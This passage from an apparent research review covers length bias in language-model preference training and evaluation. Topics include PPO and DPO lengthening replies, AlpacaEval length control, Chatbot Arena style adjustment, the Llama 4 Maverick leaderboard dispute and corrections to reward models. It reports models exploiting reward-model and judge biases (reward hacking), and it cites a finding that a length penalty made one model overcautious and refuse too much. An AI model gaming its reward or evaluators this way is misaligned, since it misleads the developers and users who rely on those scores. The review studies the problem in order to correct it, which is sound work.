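How much replies lengthen also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues trained three models on two sets of comparisons, and PPO lengthened their replies by 2% to 36%. The Alpaca model's replies grew the most, although its reward model had the weakest correlation with length of the three (0.18, compared with 0.26 and 0.39). A correlation measured on existing replies may therefore poorly predict how much training will lengthen replies.

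### What the countermeasures achieved

Singhal and colleagues first tried to control length during PPO by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model, ignoring very long replies, subtracting points for length, or rescaling the reward. Whenever training worked, replies still ended up longer than before PPO, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO.

On WebGPT, though, two of these changes removed almost half the text with little apparent loss of quality. Rescaling the reward reduced the average reply from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated annotators still chose those replies over ordinary PPO's 49% of the time. Ignoring long replies reduced the average to 127 tokens, and the annotators chose those replies 48% of the time. On Stack and RLCD, the changes that worked at all won only 41–46% of comparisons. Subtracting points for length stopped the model from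 learning on two of the three collections.

They then changed the data, in one approach by removing comparisons until the longer reply won no more often than the shorter one. On Stack, this eliminated the reward model's correlation with length, and PPO then produced replies of 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. The annotators preferred these replies to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that preference training can improve replies without lengthening them.

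The same approach failed elsewhere. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the lengths were balanced.

Another approach taught the reward model to check relevance by adding pairs that rank a reply to the right question above a reply to a different question. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the effect on the trained model again varied. On Stack, the trained model's replies won 58% of comparisons with ordinary PPO at the same length. On RLCD, they were longer than ordinary PPO's and won only 44%. DPO also lengthened replies on all three collections.

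### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Developers also rely on preferences to rank finished models. If the judges favor length, a developer can gain places by making a model wordier.

AlpacaEval ranks models by having GPT-4 Turbo compare their replies to 805 instructions with replies from a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how easily extra text could raise a score. They asked each model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and separately to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against the baseline, in percent, before and after a correction for length.

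| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. The correction estimates what the judge would have chosen if both replies had been the same length. It fits the judge's choices to

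$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *m* is the model, *b* is the baseline, and σ turns a score gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term is the difference in quality. The second depends on the difference in length, ℓ, divided by its usual spread, *s*. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others. To correct the win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero. For example, if the length term is 0.5 and the others are zero, the uncorrected win rate is 62% and the corrected one is 50%.

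Corrected scores agreed better with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were a little over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which Dubois and colleagues say fits the idea that those models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

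A developer could exploit the correction by deliberately cutting off bad answers, so that the formula attributes their losses to length. To prevent this, the researchers limited how much the length term can explain. The correction also needs replies both longer and shorter than the baseline's to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model has enough of each.

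AI judges also have problems besides length. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between their preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024, its operators added an option that adjusts the ratings for length and formatting (headers, lists and bold text). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method.

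For each feature, the formula divides the difference between the two replies' values by their sum. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens therefore count as nearly equal (20/1,020, or 0.02), while replies of 40 and 20 tokens count as very different (20/60, or 0.33). The formula estimates the models' ratings and, at the same time, how much each feature affects the votes.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such comparisons, a reply longer by that amount would win 56% of votes against an equally good opponent. That is a modest advantage in one vote, but it can be worth several places in a close ranking:

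| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus moved further when the site adjusted only for formatting than when it adjusted only for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. Long replies tend to contain more lists and headers, so adjusting for either length or formatting also removes part of the other's effect. When length is left out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111. A model's fall under the full adjustment therefore can't be attributed to length alone.

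Voters have continued to prefer longer answers. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to the formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The site, by then called LMArena (2025), found that the effects of style stayed fairly stable from April to July 2025.

By October 2026, style control was the default view of the text ranking, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. But an August 2025 entry in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) explains that the search ranking went back to the ordinary formula because style affects votes differently when models search the web. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that also adjusts for length.

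### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which was enough for second place. The rating was for "an experimental chat version", not the version that people could download.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating and changed its rules. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article notes that the old rules had not specifically forbidden customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

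The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the published replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than other models' and contained many emoticons. With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. A week after the release, the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

Adjusting for length and formatting together lowered the experimental version of Maverick by only three places, so most of the gap between second place and 32nd probably has other causes. Tone may be one of them. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version also dropped when they adjusted for style, sentiment and emoji, and that voters favored a positive tone. Emoji had almost no effect on votes overall. Ranks also exaggerate some differences, because many models have nearly the same score.

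The evidence shows that Meta entered a version of Maverick tuned to please voters, and that this version wrote long replies. Neither LMArena nor The Decoder gives a result for Maverick adjusted for length alone, so it is unclear how many places the model gained from length. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), limits the ranking to models that are generally available to the public.

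### Do people prefer length or content?

People may vote for longer answers because they contain more information. The reply about the magnet was longer and also correct. LMSYS raises the same objection to its own method. On a reasoning question, writing out the steps makes a reply longer and may also make it better, so adjusting for length could take away credit the model deserves.

AlpacaEval has the same ambiguity. Even after the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise replies won only 41.9% of comparisons with its ordinary ones. The correction may have been incomplete, or the concise replies may have left out something useful.

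But people don't always choose the longer reply. Shen and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca with a reward model designed to ignore length. Its replies were 15% shorter than those of a version trained with ordinary PPO, and human judges gave it a 57% win rate against that version, counting ties as half a win. Two AI judges gave it 60% and 61%. In another of their tests, GPT-4 preferred summaries from a model that averaged 51 tokens to those from one that averaged 220, by 58% to 42%. The model with the longer summaries was trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model, so its summaries may have been worse in other ways.

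None of these comparisons holds content fixed. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a study that comes closer, in which models that score each step of reasoning gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. This is length bias in the strict sense, but human readers may react differently from automated scorers.

Human raters also have trouble judging content. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that the raters favored some answers despite their factual errors.

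A preference also doesn't show what a reader understood. Someone might like the 400-word reply about bedroom paint because it looks thorough, and never notice that it includes the ceiling. A direct test would give some readers the facts in 50 words and others the same facts in 200, ask how they liked the reply, and check whether they could use the information. The two measures could easily differ, as satisfaction and the ability to spot mistakes did in *Is That Clear?*.

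## Correcting reward models for length

If a reward model scores long replies too generously, developers can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the simplest version, a fixed penalty per token:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here *R*_RM is the reward model's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*, *n*_tok is the number of tokens in the reply, and λ is the number of points the reply loses per 100 tokens.

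A fixed length penalty doesn't account for how much text a correct answer needs. Suppose a user gives a model the whole snowball problem at once. The right reply explains the melting and reaches 5 hours in 90 tokens. A wrong reply gives "3 hours" in 5 tokens. The reward model scores them 6 and 3 before the penalty. With λ = 2, the right reply still wins, 4.2 to 2.9. With λ = 4, it loses, 2.4 to 2.8, so training favors the wrong answer. If the right reply had needed only 40 tokens, it would have scored 4.4 and won even with λ = 4.

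### A length term for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but it lengthens replies too. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons, one of conversations with an assistant and one of Reddit post summaries. The preferred replies were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 in the conversations, 38 against 35 in the summaries), but ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long.

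As a formula, DPO's comparison of the preferred reply *y*_w with the rejected reply *y*_l is

$$u = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the fixed reference copy, and β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. Park and colleagues add a length term to the loss that training minimizes:

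$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

|*y*| is a reply's length in tokens, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The sign may look backwards, because the term is positive when the preferred reply is longer. But a positive term means that length already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from the pair.

With α = 0.01 and a difference of 100 tokens, the term is 1 if the longer reply won and −1 if the shorter one did. The strength of the push from a pair is 1 − σ of the whole bracket. At the start of training, when *u* is 0, this is 0.27 if the longer reply won and 0.73 if the shorter one did, so a pair won by the shorter reply counts 2.7 times as much. In ordinary DPO, both strengths would be 0.5.

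The length term kept replies much closer to their original length. When Park and colleagues compared models whose replies were equally long, the ones trained with the length term had win rates up to 15–20% higher, with GPT-4 as the judge. These comparisons set a model trained with the length term and a low β against an ordinary DPO model with a high β. Some of the gain may therefore come from the lower β, which lets the model move further from the starting model.

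The results were less favorable at the same β. Lamparth and colleagues read the original plots and found that, at the lowest β, the length term reduced the win rate for summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues had called the decrease statistically insignificant. But with 256 summaries per setting, an 11-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The judge's length bias could still explain part of the gap.

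The most useful finding for later work is that the length bias appears mainly in replies the trained models write themselves. DPO implies a reward for every reply, equal to β times the log ratio in the formula for *u*. On the replies in the training data, this reward had little or no correlation with length, so a developer who checked only those would have found almost no bias. On the models' own replies, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance, even with the length term.

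### Removing a length direction from the reward model

A correction can also act inside the reward model, which computes its score from the hidden state at the last token of a reply. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) look for a direction in these hidden states that correlates with length and remove it before the model computes the score.

To find the direction, they take correct answers to elementary math problems and longer versions of the same answers. They average the hidden states of each group, subtract the short average from the long one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p**. For any new reply with hidden state **h**, the corrected state is

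$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let **p** be (0.6, 0.8) and let a short reply have the hidden state (5, 10). The product **p** · **h** is 11, and subtracting 11**p** leaves (−1.6, 1.2). A padded version of the reply has the hidden state (8, 14), which is 5 units further along **p**. Its product is 16, and subtracting 16**p** also leaves (−1.6, 1.2), so both replies now get the same score.

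The researchers tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of elementary math problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong answer averaging 184 words and a right one averaging 171, then expanded the right one to an average of 477. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Short right answer | Long right answer |
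|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The older DeBERTa model shows the usual length bias. It does no better than chance when the two answers are about equally long, so its 83.7% score on long answers comes from choosing the longer text. After the correction removes that preference, the model can't do the task at all.

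The four newer models do 7.5 to 25 points worse when the right answer is long. Fein and colleagues suggest that the models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness. Removing the length direction narrows these gaps to between 3 and 6.4 points, with almost no change on short answers. The improvement was statistically significant for all of these models except Skywork-Llama-8B.

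It is less clear whether the bias has reversed. The long answers contain padding by design, and a reward model may reasonably give padding a lower score. Any mistakes Llama added while expanding the answers would also lower their scores. The reversal mostly disappears on ordinary instructions. Lamparth and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length among 64 replies to the same prompt. The three Skywork models still slightly favored longer replies (0.07 to 0.13), and only the AllenAI model slightly favored shorter ones (−0.06). A reward model can apparently penalize length in a math solution and reward it in general advice.

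The correction did little harm elsewhere. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this result non-inferior because the drop is within 5 points. That margin is lenient, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The practical benefit was also small. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 replies to each GSM8K problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and DeBERTa accounted for the entire gain. On general instructions, four of the five reward models chose better replies after the correction, by AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure. The exception was the AllenAI model, whose new choices won 46.2% of comparisons with its earlier ones.

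Fein and colleagues also found that the same reward models were biased against hedging, which bears on premature answers. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of about 23 points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 9 points on average, so the newer models were worse on this measure. Reward models like these might also give lower scores to provisional guesses. Removing a direction for hedging reduced this bias, but the same approach did not work well for the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer.

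### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Biases like these matter for length because a model can respond to all of them at once during training. To see how a length penalty affects the other biases, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on general requests, using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They set the penalty λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run.

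They then measured several features that the penalty hadn't targeted. The trained models answered 1,000 trivia questions and gave a probability that each answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. The models also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. To test sycophancy, the researchers counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected to it.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
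|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia answers right | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice answers right | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty shortened replies by 17% compared with training without a penalty. On the trivia questions, stated confidence rose from 24 to 43 points above accuracy. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left these measures about where they started, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only that test would have seen shorter replies and no downside. Sycophancy didn't change consistently.

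The four runs with the strongest penalty differed considerably. The 95% interval for their trivia accuracy is 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. With λ = 4, the changes were of borderline statistical significance.

### How the pressure moves to another feature

A length penalty lowers the reward for length, but training still makes the highest-scoring replies more likely, so it can exploit the reward model's other preferences instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

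Suppose a reply opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which takes about 9 tokens. With λ = 8, cutting the phrase reduces the length penalty by 0.7 points. If the reward model also gives hedged replies lower scores, the cut raises that score too. Now suppose a sentence checking the answer takes 20 tokens and adds 1 point to the reward model's score. The sentence is worth including without a length penalty, but with λ = 8 the penalty for it is 1.6 points, so the model does better to leave it out. Small differences like these can decide which reply GRPO reinforces in a group. Over many prompts, the model learns to write replies that are shorter and more confident, and perhaps less careful.

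This account fits the results, but the experiment tests only part of it. The researchers did not check whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher caused the shift. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, and stating higher confidence doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. The evidence that the penalty did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the pressure moved to confidence. The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

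In other set-ups, correcting for length may push the model toward other faults. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues, who applied a length penalty with a different reward model and found that the model became overcautious and refused too much, though they showed this only with examples. A length penalty could also favor sycophancy, although it did not do so in the GRPO experiment. In 14,375 replies to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, replies that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

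### Why tests on stored replies miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't show whether the correction will help, even if developers know exactly which replies are good, because the effect depends on the model they go on to train.

Their proof uses a simplified reward that adds up a reply's length, its confidence and its quality, where quality is all that people really want. The correction removes length from the sum. If a model then trains to the best balance between reward and drift, the changes in confidence and quality compared with training on the uncorrected reward are

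$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

where each ρ is a correlation among the replies the starting model writes, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The changes are in standard deviations.

Take β = 1 and a model that hedges in its longer replies, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Removing length from the reward raises confidence by 0.5. If this model's longer replies also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, quality falls by 0.5. For a model whose longer replies tend to be worse, the same correction raises quality. Nothing about the reward model or the stored replies has changed between the two cases. (The proof needs stored replies that come from somewhere other than the starting model. Replies from the starting model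 itself would reveal the correlations.)

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published method, post-hoc reward calibration, which estimates the usual score at each length and subtracts it. When replies to all prompts were pooled, the method cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and selection compare replies to the same prompt, and among those replies the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The three Skywork models went from scoring longer replies higher to scoring shorter ones higher. Calibration also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy in choosing among 64 answers to each math problem, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

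Fein and colleagues' method did better on the same tests. The two papers share several authors, however, so this wasn't an independent comparison.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward bias. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, including two where the loss appeared only in the reviewers' own retests. Another twelve reported that the trained models improved but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model had become.

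### Evening out rewards across lengths

Another approach corrects for length while training the reward model. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for a reward that would stay the same if only the length of the reply changed. They can't observe the same reply at two lengths, so they require only that rewards be statistically independent of length, a weaker condition. They sort replies into groups by length and penalize the reward model if the distribution of rewards differs between groups.

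The weaker condition can overcorrect, since longer replies in the data may be better. One variant of the method partly accounts for this by evening out rewards separately among preferred and rejected replies.

The paper reports its length results only in plots, which show better win rates for the method than for a reward model with an ordinary length penalty. The results for other biases are clearer. The researchers built a data set in which right answers usually came with the phrase "Yes, you are right." After ordinary training, the model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled replies to 93% of test prompts. The basic method reduced that share to 63%, and the variant reduced it to 20%. But on film reviews, the same variant lowered the accuracy of judging whether a review was positive by as much as 21 points, so here too a stronger correction for one bias can reduce accuracy.

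A correction can also allow for how much text each request needs. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues in which the reward model learns from the prompt how much weight to give length. GPT-4o preferred the model trained with this correction in 37% of comparisons and the model trained without it in 28%, with the rest ties. The corrected model's replies were also 13% shorter. Two corrections that suppressed length on every prompt more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply.

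### What a good test holds fixed

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the replies it produces, either by briefly training a model with the corrected reward model or by having that reward model choose among many replies. They recommend repeating the test with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They also suggest trying the correction at partial strength. If it improves quality at half strength but does harm at full strength, the full correction is too strong, whereas harm at every strength means the correction is removing something useful.

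Such a test detects side effects but doesn't isolate length, which requires varying one property of a reply at a time. For example, a user might ask how much paint they need for two coats on a wall of 4 by 2.5 metres. A good short reply gives 2 litres and mentions the assumed coverage of 10 square metres per litre. A second version could state the same facts in three times as many words, changing only the length. Others could keep the length and change the figure to 4 litres, leave out the coverage assumption, or add a hedge. Comparing the scores would show whether the reward model responds to length, correctness, the stated assumption or hedging.

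Fein and colleagues' math test holds the final answer fixed, but the longer versions also contain more explanation and differ in style. The GRPO experiment measures correctness on trivia and multiple-choice questions, which need only short answers. It doesn't show whether the shorter replies to ordinary requests left out anything the user needed.

Holding length fixed can reveal biases that a length correction would not fix. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from their GRPO experiment, that used rewrites of the same length. The reward model favored 10 of the 17 features tested even though a strong language model judged that they made the replies worse. The 10 included triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

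None of these experiments measured what a length penalty does when a request is underspecified. A penalty on length alone would favor premature answers to such requests. If a user asks "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?", a bare "9.4 litres" is shorter than a question about the walls and much shorter than a provisional guess.

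## Longer output when a question cannot be answered

Without a length penalty, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about an underspecified question and still end with a guess. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 for the value of *a* and gave it no other information. The model reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

That answer is premature, and most of the text before it is reasoning. Fan and colleagues counted the reasoning and the visible reply together, so the lengths they report are a better measure of waiting time and cost than of how much a user has to read.

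### Math problems with a missing premise

The researchers made 990 questions that can't be answered. Fifty are formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). Another 300 combine the story from one elementary problem with the question from another, so a story about Paco's cookies ends with a question about how many pencils "she" has. Another 582 are GSM8K problems with one number deleted, not counting those that people found were still solvable and removed. The last 58 are competition problems with a necessary fact removed.

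The table shows results for the GSM8K problems. The first three models are ordinary chat models and the other four are reasoning models. The "distilled" model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1's replies.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
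| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When a problem was missing a number, the reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much as when it was complete, while the chat models wrote slightly less. Much of the extra text was hesitation. DeepSeek R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per reply when a number was missing, compared with about 4 times when the problem was complete.

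Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking, but o1's results don't fit that conclusion well. It abstained slightly more often than any of the chat models, and on the competition problems it abstained 31% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 4% for DeepSeek R1. Finding the gap in a competition problem takes some mathematics, so o1's reasoning may have helped there. The mismatched stories require very little mathematics, and GPT-4o abstained on 96% of them in an average of 122 tokens, while DeepSeek R1 abstained on 84% in about 2,000.

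### Noticing the gap and continuing

GPT-4o also checked each step of four open models' reasoning for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. On the GSM8K problems, DeepSeek R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its replies, on average at the second of about 54 steps. It abstained in only 16.5%, so in at least 79% it expressed a doubt but didn't abstain. A model that doubted every problem would also score highly on this measure, so the early doubts don't prove that DeepSeek R1 could tell incomplete problems from complete ones.

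In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models noticed missing information much less often. They included questions on history, science and medical diagnosis as well as math, and checked whether the models recognized the gap in their reasoning. A distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters recognized that information was missing in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%. The newer Qwen3-30B-Thinking recognized it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%.

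In their data, most failures came from gaps that the model never detected. The distilled model missed the gap in 55% of its replies, and detected it but still answered in 27%. These results may differ from those of Fan and colleagues because the subjects were harder or because the criterion for detection was stricter. Either way, a remedy that only makes models act on the gaps they detect would leave many premature answers.

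### Whether newer models still write more

The extra length looks smaller in the 2026 results. Qwen3-30B-Thinking averaged 2,839 tokens on incomplete questions and 2,659 on complete ones, a difference of 7%, compared with 54% for the older distilled model. These averages come from mixed sets of questions, so some of the difference may be due to subject matter.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares people with open reasoning models from six families. Four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, 20% more than the 1,055 they averaged on answerable ones. Across the larger group, the researchers estimated an 85% probability that unanswerable questions produced longer reasoning, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Their prompt warned that information might be missing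 and told the models to stop as soon as they noticed that it was, which probably reduced the difference.

The 83 people in the analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They also recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. But they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything, which is easier than deciding unprompted not to answer.

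The ordinary chat versions of the same models were better at abstaining, and their replies were about equally long for both kinds of question. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training, but released versions of a model can differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Shi and colleagues found that RLVR on complete problems made four models abstain less. This is better evidence for the effect on abstention, but not for the effect on length.

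Models still often fail to abstain, even where the extra length has shrunk. Before any further training, the open and closed models that Gu and colleagues tested abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of underspecified questions.

### Padding when a model is unsure

A model can also fail to find or work out an answer even when the question supplies the information needed. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) studied what 14 models wrote in such cases. They use the term "verbosity compensation" for a reply that could be shorter without losing information, even though the prompt asked the model to be as concise as possible.

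To make verbosity easy to measure, the researchers kept only questions with a correct answer of at most three words and counted any reply longer than three tokens as verbose. They sorted verbose replies that weren't fully correct into five types. One type is vague, as when a model asked for the size of a data set replied "It is very large" instead of 3029. Another lists several answers, apparently to cover several possibilities, as when another model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" and the answer was bunny costumes. The other three types repeat the question, add details or add formatting.

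Every model did this on every set of questions. GPT-4o's replies were verbose 29% of the time on average, from 15% on general-knowledge questions to 50% on questions about books and film scripts. The paper's abstract gives only the 50% figure. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, about 14%.

Verbose replies were also wrong more often. The researchers scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained, which should favor longer replies. Concise replies still scored 12 points higher on average. The gap was largest for questions about research papers, where GPT-4o scored 70 when it was concise and 44 when it was verbose. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose replies scored 9 points higher on one set of long documents.

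Uncertainty could explain both the length and the errors. In the four models the researchers checked, longer replies came with greater uncertainty. They measured uncertainty in open models by how low a probability the model had given its own words, and in a closed model by how much its repeated answers differed. They also looked at the first word of one example reply. When no answer stood out, the model started with a safe word from the question, such as "Average", and had to continue because a sentence can't end there.

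A hard question can cause both padding and a wrong answer, so finding them together doesn't show that padding causes the error. Asking the model to leave out the extra words wouldn't supply a fact it lacks. The same applies to long reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1's errors on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs were concentrated in replies of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, but the harder questions may also have needed more steps.

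Length can still be a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues gave each question to a weaker model first and passed it to a stronger one if the reply was verbose. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, 16% of final replies were verbose, compared with 29% for GPT-4o alone. Some of that improvement comes from having two chances at a short reply.

### How GRPO favors long wrong answers

One model can easily learn to overthink from another's replies. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's replies to unanswerable formulas. Its replies to GSM8K questions then became much longer, especially when a number was missing from the question, and it abstained less often. The researchers suspect that overthinking starts in reinforcement learning with too little control of length, but their experiment only shows that models can learn it by imitation.

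Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a possible cause in GRPO's formula. Leaving out the limit on the size of each update, training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

Here *A*ᵢ is again the advantage of answer *i* in a group of *G*, |*o*ᵢ| is the answer's length in tokens, and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. Dividing by |*o*ᵢ| spreads each answer's advantage over all its tokens.

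In the earlier group of one right answer and three wrong ones, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. That works out to −0.0058 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. A short right answer also gets more credit per token than a long one, so training favors shorter answers when the model is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

The corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets the same penalty per token as one of 100, and ten times the total penalty. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never got right. In the example, the advantages become +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

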